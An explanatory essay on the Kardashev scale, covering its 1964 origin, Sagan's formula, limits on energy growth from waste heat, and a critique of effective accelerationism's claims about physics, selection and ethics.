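# The Kardashev scale and the case for accelerating technology: the cost of delay weighed against existential risk

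## What does the Kardashev scale measure, and where does humanity stand on it?

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published it in 1964 with three types: a civilisation at roughly Earth's level, one that uses the whole output of its star, and one that can use the energy of a galaxy. He wanted to know what kind of radio signal astronomers could hope to find. Since then the scale has moved from astronomy into arguments about humanity's future. Prisco reports in *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s* that in 2026 Musk described a planned constellation of up to a million SpaceX satellites as a first step towards the second type.

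Those arguments are mostly about how fast technology should advance. If technology could make the future vastly larger and better, each year of delay may lose enormous value, and going slowly looks like a grave mistake. But some of the technologies that would take humanity up the scale might also destroy it, so going slowly could be sensible if it makes humanity safer. The answer depends on how large the risks are and on ethics, particularly whether people who do not yet exist should count.

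### A scale for radio astronomers

In the early 1960s, astronomers had only just begun to listen for other civilisations, and nobody was sure how strong a transmission had to be for a telescope on Earth to detect it. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) traces the Kardashev scale to that practical question.

Power matters here for a geometric reason. A transmitter that broadcasts in all directions spreads its power P over a sphere of area 4πd² by the time the signal has travelled a distance d, so a dish of area A collects only PA/4πd². To turn that into a message, Kardashev divided the received power by an energy per bit large enough to stand out from the receiver's noise. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives the figure he used as 100 k_B T, where T is the noise temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant,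 which converts a temperature into an energy. The result is a rate of transmission:

bits per second = (PA / 4πd²) / (100 k_B T)

At a fixed bit rate, sending a signal ten times as far takes a hundred times the power. It takes about 10^15 watts, roughly fifty times humanity's current power use, to broadcast in all directions a signal that a 100-metre dish could detect from 1,000 light years away. A civilisation like ours can listen for signals from across the galaxy but cannot broadcast that far, so Kardashev expected the transmissions to come from societies with far more power.

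The table lists Kardashev's three types alongside the round figures that later became standard, which come from a 1973 proposal by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

| Type | Kardashev's description (1964) | Kardashev's figure | Standard figure after Sagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | technology close to Earth's level at the time | 4×10^12 W | 10^16 W |
| II | harnesses the energy its own star radiates | 4×10^26 W | 10^26 W |
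| III | has energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4×10^37 W | 10^36 W |

The astronomer Ćirković (2016), who reviewed the scale's first fifty years, stresses that Kardashev meant it as a rule of thumb for planning searches, not as a theory of how intelligence develops. The types follow the way matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies, because those are the objects astronomers can point a telescope at.

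The descriptions are imprecise. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so a civilisation around a red dwarf could use the entire output of "its own star" and still fall well short of 4×10^26 W. Nielsen also points out that it is unclear whether a Type II civilisation must take its energy from its star or could use an equal amount from another source. Kardashev's wording for Type II suggests that the energy must come from the star, but his wording for Type III suggests that an equal amount from any source would count.

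### Which Type I?

Humanity long ago passed Kardashev's own figure for Type I, 4×10^12 W. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That averages about 1.9×10^13 W over the year, nearly five times Kardashev's figure. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, puts world energy production at 4.95×10^12 W in 1965, which was already above Kardashev's figure a year after he published it.

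Yet popular accounts usually place humanity below Type I, at about 0.7, because they use Sagan's definition of Type I instead of Kardashev's. Sagan wanted finer divisions, so he proposed calling a civilisation with 10^16 W "Type 1.0", one with 10^17 W "Type 1.1", and so on. This gave the scale even steps but raised the threshold for Type I by a factor of 2,500. Sagan gave no reason for choosing 10^16 W. Ćirković writes that Sagan's version agrees with Kardashev's estimates to within an order of magnitude, but this is true only for Type II. The two versions differ by a factor of 40 for Type III and 2,500 for Type I.

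Other writers then gave the higher figure a physical meaning by defining a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the energy available to its planet, which generally means all the sunlight that falls on it. For Earth that is 1.74×10^17 W at the top of the atmosphere. Gurses notes that the earliest known use of this definition dates from 1994, thirty years after Kardashev's paper. *Starry Messages* (2010), on the search for large alien structures, adopts it with a rounded 2×10^17 W and gives Kardashev's original figure in brackets. Some definitions give no number. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) uses the engineer Robert Zubrin's definition, in which a Type I civilisation has "achieved full mastery of all its planet's resources". The physicist Michio Kaku adds control over volcanoes, weather and earthquakes.

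The sunlight-based threshold for Type I is more than 40,000 times Kardashev's figure, so saying that humanity is "not yet Type I" means little without specifying the threshold in watts. Most ratings of humanity now use Sagan's threshold of 10^16 W, which has the advantage of being the same for every planet and star.

### Working out the number

Sagan described his steps in words and printed no equation, but they amount to this one, with P in watts:

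K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

The logarithm counts factors of ten in power. Subtracting six puts the scale's zero at a million watts, and dividing by ten makes each whole step a ten-billion-fold increase in power.

Humanity uses about 2×10^13 W. The logarithm of that figure is 13.30, and subtracting six and then dividing by ten gives K = 0.73. The Sun radiates 3.8×10^26 W, whose logarithm is 26.58, so a civilisation that captured all of its light would have K = 2.06. Kardashev's original Type I has a K of 0.66 and his Type III has a K of 3.16.

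Each tenth of a point on the scale represents a tenfold increase in power, so the decimals are easy to misread. At 0.73, humanity uses about 0.2 per cent of the 10^16 W that defines Type I, not nearly three-quarters of it, and would need to multiply its supply more than 500 times to get there. Energy use has grown nearly fivefold since Kardashev wrote, which has raised humanity's rating from 0.66 to 0.73. Prisco cites a 2023 study that projects a rise from 0.7276 to 0.7449 by 2060, which would require about 50 per cent more energy.

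Each whole step on the scale is a ten-billion-fold increase in power, a factor larger than the world's population. At its 2025 rate of consumption, humanity would need over 600,000 years to use the energy the Sun emits in one second.

Because the scale compresses large differences in power, rough data are good enough. Gurovich uses another data series and finds 20.16×10^12 W for 2024, about 6 per cent above the Energy Institute's figure for 2025, but the rating still rounds to 0.73. Changes of definition matter more than measurement errors. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) set Type II at the Sun's actual output instead of 10^26 W, which alone lowers every rating by about 0.06, and they put humanity at 0.67. They also report that published ratings of present-day humanity range from 0.55 to 0.76, which they attribute to differing definitions of K. Comparing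 ratings to the second decimal place is therefore only useful when they come from the same formula.

### Collecting a star's output

No civilisation can reach Type II by gathering sunlight on a planet. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. To catch the rest, a civilisation would have to put collectors all the way round its star.

The physicist Freeman Dyson had made that suggestion in 1960, and Kardashev named it as his example of a Type II civilisation. The proposal in Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, takes up barely a page and consists mainly of four estimates:

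- Population and industry that grow by 1 per cent a year expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, which is very little time in the life of a star.
- Taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would need about 10^44 ergs (10^37 joules), the energy the Sun radiates in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a shell two to three metres thick.
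- A shell of that thickness could be habitable and could hold the machinery to exploit the sunlight that falls on its inner side.

Dyson thought it remarkable that these quantities fitted together, and inferred that population pressure would drive an intelligent species to build something like this shell within a few thousand years of industrialising, "barring accidents". His inference depends mostly on the growth rate, and whether any civilisation could sustain that rate for so long is disputed. He argued only that other species might have built such a shell, not that humanity would.

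Astronomers can search for a Dyson sphere, a shell that absorbs a star's light, without any cooperation from the civilisation that built it. The shell must give off the same energy as heat. At a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin, it would glow in the infrared at a wavelength of around 10 microns, where Earth's atmosphere is transparent. Later designs mostly replace the shell with a swarm of separate mirrors or solar panels, which would give off much the same waste heat. Prisco describes a 2024 survey of five million stars in the Milky Way that looked for this heat and found seven candidates, any of which may be a false positive. The astronomer Jason Wright takes the result to mean that Dyson spheres, if they exist, are extremely rare.

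### What a count of watts leaves out

Several people have tried to extend or repair the scale. Robert Gray's 2020 version adds a Type 0 at 10^6 W and a Type 4 at 10^46 W, roughly the scale of the observable universe. It also adds scales for stored information, population and the mass of what a civilisation has built. Sagan had already suggested using letters to rate how much information a civilisation has, starting with A for a million bits.

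The cosmologist John Barrow instead ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A Type I-minus civilisation can build and mine at the scale of its members' bodies. Type II-minus civilisations control genes, III-minus molecules, IV-minus atoms, V-minus atomic nuclei and VI-minus elementary particles, while Type Ω-minus civilisations can reshape space and time. Barrow judged in 1998 that humanity had only just entered IV-minus. Gurses puts it at VI-minus because laboratories can set the spin of a single electron to a chosen value. The difference between the two ratings shows how much a rating on this scale depends on what counts as manipulation.

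Barrow's scale relates to efficiency, which K does not measure. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has risen about sixfold in 75 years, which raises K by less than 0.08 on Sagan's formula. Gurses calculates that the energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 500 billion, over nearly the same period. That improvement is one of the largest technological changes of the century, but it has barely affected K except through the power that the extra computers draw.

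The scale, however, counts wasted energy in full. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, according to the think tank Ember in its foreword to the same Energy Institute review. If engineers halved that loss and people kept enjoying the same services, humanity's rating would fall slightly. Gurovich makes this objection formally, arguing that power measures how much energy flows through a civilisation but not what that energy achieves. Gurovich proposes dividing world energy production by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, which seems a poor substitute because it would tie a whole civilisation's rating to the machines of a single industry. Gurses offers a more general index, which adds a measure of energy efficiency to K and so ranks civilisations by how many physical operations they could perform each second.

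None of these revisions measures whether life in a high-ranking civilisation is any good. A society could reach Type II and be miserable, or reach it with nobody left alive. Energy is a means to other ends, so a rise in K is a reason to hurry only if the power goes towards something of value and hurrying does not put that value at risk.

### Terms for weighing speed against safety

The case for haste begins with *opportunity cost*, the value that would have existed had a technology or settlement come earlier. If a vaccine that would save 1,000 lives a year reaches patients two years later than it could have, 2,000 people die whom it would have saved, although nobody did anything that looks like harm. The same reasoning applies to starlight that radiates away unused, if its energy could have supported people.

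The case for caution rests on *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if it killed no one, because it would rule out any better future.

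*Expected value* is the usual way to compare a certain benefit with an uncertain disaster. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If rushing a medical technology would certainly save 50 million lives but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, so by this measure the rush would be worth it. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and the rush would not be worth it. The expected loss equals the lives saved when the chance is 1 in 160. Not everyone accepts expected value as a guide to action, especially when the probabilities are tiny or little better than guesses.

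The sum also left out everyone who might live later, and moral philosophers disagree about how to count them. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, including the welfare of people who would otherwise never exist. If humanity's survival would lead to a trillion further good lives (an illustrative figure), then even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means a billion lives lost in expectation, far more than the 50 million. But if rushing would also bring forward the settlement of new worlds, the total view counts the extra lives lived there in the meantime in favor of speed. Someone who holds this view therefore has strong reasons for both speed and safety, and has to work out which are stronger.

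On the *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. A couple who decide against having a child therefore deprive nobody, however happy the child would have been, whereas on the total view that missing life is a loss. In the medical example, the trillion possible lives no longer count, and the comparison is again between 50 million lives and 8 million. Extinction is still a disaster because it kills everyone alive, and a late cure is still a disaster for the patients who die waiting. Whether to hurry then depends on which danger is greater for people living now.

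## Can energy use keep growing up the scale?

Modest growth in energy use would take humanity to Type II if it continued long enough, but it cannot continue that long on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and at recent growth rates that heat would make the planet dangerously warm within about three centuries. Any further growth would have to happen in space.

### The arithmetic of compound growth

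Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year takes the same time over every doubling. The wait between one level and another is

years = ln(target / start) / ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 W, so Type I on Sagan's definition, 10^16 W, is a factor of 500 away. The logarithm of 500 is 6.21, and at 1 per cent a year the divisor is 0.00995, which gives about 620 years. The table repeats the sum for two larger targets and for growth of 2.3 per cent a year. That rate is close to the average since the 1960s, and it multiplies energy use by ten each century.

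| Growth per year | Doubling time | Type I (10^16 W) | All sunlight reaching Earth (1.74×10^17 W) | The Sun's full output (3.8×10^26 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 620 years | 910 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.3% | 30 years | 270 years | 400 years | 1,350 years |

In 1964 Kardashev calculated that if humanity's power use grew by 1 per cent a year from 4×10^12 W, it would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion stars in 5,800. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes the passage, in which he admits that the figures look very high but sees no reason why growth should slow much. Humanity now uses five times the power he started from, which shortens the wait for Type II by only about 160 years. The growth rate matters far more, since halving it roughly doubles the wait.

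A civilisation cannot become Type III on Kardashev's timetable. His figures leave 2,600 years between matching the energy output of one star and matching that of a galaxy, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, as the physicist Thomas Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). A civilisation cannot collect energy from stars it has not had time to reach, so exponential growth has to end somewhere between Type II and Type III, whatever the technology.

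### What the energy record can show

Gurovich tests Kardashev's assumption against annual world energy production from 1965 to 2024, using three curves: exponential growth at 1 per cent a year, exponential growth at the best-fitting rate, and a straight line. The 1 per cent curve fits badly because energy use grew faster than that. The best-fitting exponential rate is 2.01 per cent a year, and the best-fitting straight line adds 2.44×10^11 W every year. These two fit about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure for comparing models differ by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 18, so the data don't show which is right.

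Exponential growth would bring energy use to the Sun's output around the year 3547. With linear growth, reaching even Type I would take about 41,000 years, and reaching Type II would take 1.6×10^15 years, some 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Gurovich concludes that no realistic path leads to Type II, but the statistics do not support this. The paper calls growth "sub-exponential", although the test it uses cannot distinguish a line from an exponential, and growth above 1 per cent is little evidence that growth will stop. Gurovich also objects that energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, which is inconsistent with a formula for constant positive growth, but Kardashev was describing a trend over millennia, which can include bad years. The quoted margin of error, 0.03 percentage points, is too narrow because it is calculated as if each year's error were independent, although Gurovich finds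 that good and bad years cluster. In the paper, only the waste-heat limit rules out exponential growth, and that physical argument applies to a civilisation confined to its planet.

Growth appears to be slowing in the same data. If world energy production has risen in a straight line, by 2.44×10^11 W a year, then its annual growth rate fell from about 5 per cent in 1965 to 1.2 per cent in 2024. Murphy also sees growth weakening over the past 50 years, and expects it to weaken further because fossil fuels, which made most of it possible, are a finite store. But the record covers only about two doublings and Type II is 44 doublings away, so no curve fitted to the record can settle whether growth will continue that far.

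Forecasts for the next few decades have firmer ground to stand on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on national data about economic output, population and climate. They fed it existing forecasts of those variables for 42 large countries, and used a second statistical model to estimate what share of world energy use those countries would account for. World energy use comes out at 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, more than 50 per cent above the 2020 level, and humanity's rating at 0.7474. (The figure of 0.7449 that Prisco cites comes from a version published in 2023.)

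That rating is slightly ahead of Kardashev's schedule. His growth rate of 1 per cent a year raises K by only 0.017 in 40 years, and Zhang and colleagues project a rise of 0.020. Their projected growth slows later, and the rating reaches only 0.7534 in 2100. If they assume that nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and has the same effect as the Second Industrial Revolution, the rating in 2100 is 0.7719, which is still only about 5×10^13 W, or half a per cent of the Type I threshold.

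The team's method may produce forecasts that are too low. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot return a value higher than any in that data, which is a problem when forecasting growth. The uncertainty in the countries' share of the total also reaches 50 per cent by about 2045. The team says such models work only while the structure of energy supply stays much the same.

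### More energy and more space

In Kardashev's types, a civilisation's power use rises as it spreads from planet to star to galaxy. In a companion paper to the scenario study, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) separate these two kinds of growth: a civilisation could spread widely while using little energy, or use far more energy without spreading much.

They illustrate the point with ten scenarios for around the year 3000. Haqq-Misra and colleagues built these by listing 5,760 combinations of political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding the self-contradictory ones. The table shows five of the ten scenarios, with annual energy use converted to watts.

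| Scenario | Reach | Power | Growth per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land: people have given up most technology | Earth | 10^12 W | none |
| Golden Age: abundance, with small settlements in space | Venus to Neptune | 2.5×10^13 W | none |
| Out of Eden: a restored Earth, with industry elsewhere | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | 6×10^13 W | none |
| Sword of Damocles: a fragile, heavily engineered biosphere | Venus to the Kuiper Belt | 6×10^14 W | 0.35% |
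| Deus Ex Machina: sentient AI leaves Earth and expands | Mercury to the edge of the solar system | 3×10^17 W | 0.98% |

In the Golden Age scenario, people reach Neptune using little more energy than humanity uses now. Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario passes Type I or grows at close to Kardashev's rate of 1 per cent a year. In that scenario, AI drives the growth and humans stay on Earth. Of the other nine scenarios, five are stable, three grow slowly, and one swings between growth and collapse.

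One scenario in ten does not mean a 10 per cent chance, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues make no claim about which futures are likelier, and they excluded human extinction from the start. They also assumed that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, roughly today's world average, so total energy use in these futures can rise only if the population does. The scenarios show that a technological society need not follow Kardashev's path, but they don't rule out that ours will.

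### The waste-heat limit

A car's motion ends up as heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a computer's electricity ends up as heat in the room. Heat from fossil fuel, fission or fusion adds to what the Sun supplies, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

Waste heat currently adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, which is 2×10^13 W divided by Earth's surface area of 5.1×10^14 square metres. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gas emissions contribute.

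At 10^16 W the same division gives 19.6 watts per square metre. Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, averaged over its surface, so waste heat would add 8 per cent to the planet's income of energy. Earth would then warm until it radiated 8 per cent more to space. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a small amount of warming is enough:

new temperature / old temperature = (1 + 19.6/238)^(1/4) ≈ 1.02

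Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, and 2 per cent of that is about 5 °C. Balbi and Lingam apply the same ratio to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, which gives 5.8 °C. Neither figure includes feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would trap more heat.

A Type I civilisation that ran on fusion and stayed on Earth would therefore be close to Balbi and Lingam's first danger threshold, a rise of 6 °C. They chose it because ecological models suggest that rapid warming on this scale could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Their second threshold is a rise of 42 °C, at which the planet could lose much of its water. By their equation, that would take about 9×10^16 W, which humanity would reach in some 370 years at 2.3 per cent growth or 840 years at 1 per cent. To show that such growth will stop, Murphy calculates that at 2.3 per cent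 the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

These crude models treat the whole Earth as having one temperature, but the details hardly matter when growth is exponential. If engineers cut waste heat to a tenth, growth at 2.3 per cent would cancel the gain in a century. Balbi and Lingam give a limit of less than about 1,000 years for growth of 1 per cent, but they count from around 1800, so more than 200 of those years have already passed.

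Ground-based solar power raises the limit, because most of the light that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. The only extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Perfectly efficient black panels would add about 30 per cent as much heat as a non-solar source of the same power, or just under 2 °C of warming at 10^16 W. Real panels turn most of the light they absorb directly into heat, so they would cause more warming for the same power. At 20 per cent efficiency, panels supplying 10^16 W would cover an area about equal to all of Earth's land, even if the atmosphere blocked no light. Ground-based solar power also cannot exceed the 1.74×10^17 W of sunlight that reaches Earth, which caps K at about 1.12.

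People could also shade the planet with reflective particles in the atmosphere or screens in space. Offsetting 10^16 W of waste heat would mean blocking about 8 per cent of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. A civilisation whose energy use kept growing would have to block more and more sunlight, leaving less for solar power.

### Moving industry off the planet

Industry can avoid overheating Earth by moving off the planet. Machines in orbit around the Sun can shed their heat straight into space, and a factory on a lifeless world has no biosphere to overheat. Balbi and Lingam accept that a civilisation could pass Type I this way, perhaps without shortening its lifespan. SpaceX's planned orbital data centres would be a very small step towards moving industry off Earth.

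Power collected in space and beamed down to Earth still ends up as heat on Earth, so the activity that uses it has to move off the planet too. Earth could still use 10^15 W, fifty times what humanity uses today, with only about half a degree of warming before feedbacks. The waste-heat limit therefore restricts what people can do on Earth but doesn't stop a civilisation from reaching Type II, although almost everything such a civilisation did would happen somewhere else.

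Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that waste heat might push a civilisation to expand into space, so that its energy use and its reach would again grow together. It is unclear whether industry could move quickly enough. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, the heat would become dangerous in less than 300 years, which is a short time for moving most of an economy off its planet, even if it is long for engineering.

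### Getting more from the same power

People may not need to use more energy to live better. Murphy estimates that the world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, of which roughly 2 points come from using more energy and 1 from producing more economic output per joule. If output per joule could keep rising for ever, living standards could too, even at constant power.

Murphy doubts it, arguing that less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency remains in most uses. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Computing has been a huge exception so far, with the 11.7 orders of magnitude that Gurses calculates, but computation can't replace food or heating.

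His second argument is about services that need few physical resources, such as counselling or art dealing. If resource use stopped growing when it made up half the economy, and the economy kept growing tenfold each century, physical goods would make up 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free relative to income, and he says one person could buy up the supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling, so economic growth must stop too.

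This argument is less convincing than the physics. Farming accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American economy, even though food is essential, and no one has bought up the whole supply. Anyone who tried would drive up the price long before they finished. There may be some floor under the physical share of the economy, but the argument does not establish how high it is. Murphy also grants that innovation and other improvements in quality could continue after measured growth ends, and these are what matter to someone who cares about welfare.

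By contrast, Garrett, Grasselli and Keen found that from 1980 to 2017 world energy use kept a constant ratio to all the inflation-adjusted economic output the world had ever produced. Accumulated output rises even when the economy isn't growing, so if the ratio always held, energy use would have to keep rising too. But two quantities that both rise smoothly for 38 years can keep a steady ratio without one determining the other, and energy use fell in 2009 while accumulated output kept rising.

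Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite research suggesting that 75 gigajoules per person a year is enough for a high-quality life today. The world already produces about that much for each person alive, though it shares it very unequally. On that estimate, people now living do not need a Type I civilisation to live well. More power would instead allow a larger population. At 75 gigajoules each, 10^16 W could support about 4 trillion people. That is an enormous gain on the total view, but hardly a reason to climb the scale on the person-affecting view.

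## Why do some technologists treat climbing the scale as a goal?

Kardashev ranked civilisations so that astronomers would know what signals to look for. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, turned his ranking into a goal. Its founders argue that physics favours civilisations that use more energy, and that people should help this process along. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now names Type II as a goal in its official filings, but for more practical reasons. AI needs a lot of electricity, and space has far more sunlight than Earth.

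### The founding notes of e/acc

The movement's basic text is a set of bullet points from July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by two people who wrote as Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs AI chips. The investor Marc Andreessen called him a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

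The notes are loosely written, but their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Matter with an outside supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into heat.
2. Life, evolution, intelligence and markets are all examples of this process.
3. Adaptation depends on variety, and central control suppresses variety.
4. People ought to help the process along, which Verdon and bayeslord describe as following the "will of the universe".
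5. People should therefore speed up technology, let free markets find uses for it, and expand beyond the solar system, where most of the free energy is.

The first three steps are claims about how the world works, but the fourth is an ethical claim, which Verdon and bayeslord state as an aim without arguing for it.

The notes on e/acc say it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that future minds need not be biological. They predict that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. If AI replaced humanity and went on expanding, most people who worry about existential risk would call it a catastrophe, but by the reasoning in the notes it could count as a success.

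This success would have little value if the machines felt nothing. Verdon and bayeslord dismiss the worry, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They suggest that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is large and complex enough, but this is a guess. If consciousness uses energy and another mechanism can do the same work with less, competition would tend to eliminate consciousness.

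### Does physics favour civilisations that use more energy?

Verdon put the physical claim most strongly in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), where he said that configurations of matter better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". He relies on physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which tries to explain how lifelike order can arise in matter that keeps receiving energy from outside.

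The exponential comes from a relation in statistical physics that compares a process with the same process run backwards:

chance of a path / chance of its exact reverse = e^(Q / k_B T)

Here Q is the heat released into surroundings at temperature T. For one joule at room temperature, the exponent is about 2.4×10^20, which is why nobody sees a burnt match reassemble itself.

Verdon's claim depends on comparing one forward path with another, which the formula does not do. A barrel of oil would release about 6 billion joules if it burned, yet it can lie underground for 100 million years because nothing sets it alight. England does compare different outcomes, and the energy a system absorbs on the way to an outcome can make it more likely. But an outcome's likelihood also depends on the energy of the final state and on how easily the system can reach it. Giving off more heat is an advantage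 only when these other factors are equal. Verdon and bayeslord extend the idea to companies and states without working out what the other factors would be.

Verdon also told Fridman that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. He is right because he counts the energy people use in machines, which averages about 2,400 watts each. A resting adult's body alone gives off about 100 watts, close to the roughly 90 watts that a dark 70-kilogram rock absorbs in full midday sun and turns into heat. Human activity makes little difference to the heat produced on the planet as a whole. Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times humanity's power use, and would turn it into heat even if nobody lived here.

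An accelerationist could correctly reply that a Type II civilisation would produce entropy far faster than a lifeless solar system. Most starlight never hits a planet and might cross empty space for billions of years, but a civilisation that surrounded its star would turn that light into heat straight away. That doesn't mean such civilisations are likely to arise. If physics favoured them exponentially, astronomers might expect to see many, but the search for Dyson spheres that Prisco describes found only a few doubtful candidates. Perhaps life rarely gets started. If so, the bias towards greater energy use is too weak to overcome the obstacles, and it offers little assurance about humanity's future.

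### Do economies evolve as species do?

For the third step, Verdon and bayeslord rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as follows: the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version of it does apply to economies. Suppose each firm i has a share p_i of the market and grows at its own fixed rate f_i. As the faster firms gain share, the average growth rate rises:

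rate of change of the average = sum of p_i × (f_i − average)²

The right-hand side is the variance. If two firms of equal size grow at 2 and 6 per cent a year, the average growth rate is 4 per cent and the variance is 0.0004, so the average initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If both firms grew at 4 per cent, the average would not rise.

The formula holds only while each firm's growth rate stays fixed. In a fishery, for example, the boats that catch the most fish earn the most and expand, until the stock collapses and every boat loses money. Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. Once the firm growing at 6 per cent dominates the market, the average growth rate stays at 6 per cent unless somebody invents something better. "Fitness" here means only growth, so a company that sells a harmful product, such as tobacco, can be very fit.

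Verdon and bayeslord also oppose central control because they think regulators use models too simple for a chaotic economy, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top affects everything below. These are reasonable objections to planning a whole economy, but weaker ones to ordinary regulation. A ban on leaded petrol does not require a government to predict the car market, and it leaves manufacturers free to compete on everything else. If the economy is too chaotic for anyone to foresee a rule's effects, accelerationists also cannot foresee that a powerful technology will turn out well without one.

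The theorem is least helpful for technologies that could kill everyone, because selection works only if some people survive. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers go elsewhere. But if 100 laboratories each ran an experiment with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them ended it. Verdon and bayeslord like the idea of many small "network states" that try out different forms of government and compete for members. These states would add variety, but all of them would be exposed to the same pandemic or uncontrolled AI.

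Verdon's best answer is that centralisation is dangerous too. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025), he warns that whoever ran a single AI system for the whole world could shape what everyone thinks. He wants individuals to own powerful AI as a deterrent to tyranny, much as some Americans regard gun ownership. This is a serious concern even for supporters of caution, since a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. But it is an argument for having many developers, who could still move slowly under common rules. Wide ownership also doesn't help much where attack is easier than defence. For example, owning a powerful AI model doesn't prevent someone from catching an engineered virus. This is one reason some technologists prefer d/acc, a variant of accelerationism that puts defensive technologies first.

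### Does any duty follow from the physics?

Even if the first three steps were sound, the fourth would not follow, because facts about what happens do not by themselves show what anyone should do. This is the *is–ought* problem, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume. For example, gravity makes people fall, but it does not follow that they should jump. A reader's comment under the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil.

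If physics guarantees that civilisation will expand, nobody needs to push for it. But if physics only makes expansion more likely, people can still choose against it, and its advocates need to give them some other reason to choose it.

Verdon gave Fridman some reasons based on human welfare. He thinks that pessimism and optimism are partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect a better future are more likely to build one. He also argues that people cooperate more when the economy is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking one. Both claims are plausible, but neither depends on thermodynamics.

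Making the fourth step conditional is probably the best way to repair it. Values survive only if the people or machines that hold them survive, and those who fall far behind in energy and technology may be conquered or outcompeted. Anyone who wants their values to last therefore has a reason to support growth. This argument avoids Hume's problem because it starts from something people already want. But it supports only enough growth to survive competition, which may be much less than the fastest possible, and it counts against growth that endangers survival. It also gives humans little reason to welcome successors that do not share their values.

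Many people who favour speed use none of this reasoning. They commonly argue that slowing AI leads to deaths by delaying medical advances, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the notes are right about physics.

### Is energy use good in itself?

Early in the notes, Verdon and bayeslord describe life as turning free energy into entropy, but by the end they describe the goal as turning free energy into "utility". Producing entropy doesn't necessarily produce utility. A forest fire, for example, produces a lot of entropy but is useless to most of the animals in its path. If the goal is utility, a higher Kardashev rating is not enough.

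Verdon seemed to accept this distinction in 2025. He told The Atlas Society that e/acc is about producing more energy and climbing the Kardashev scale, and that turning energy into intelligence or value more efficiently is a separate task, which Extropic works on. He said its chips would use between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the usual energy for certain probabilistic algorithms. Verdon would presumably expect people to use the saved energy to run far more programs, but then the benefit would come from the programs.

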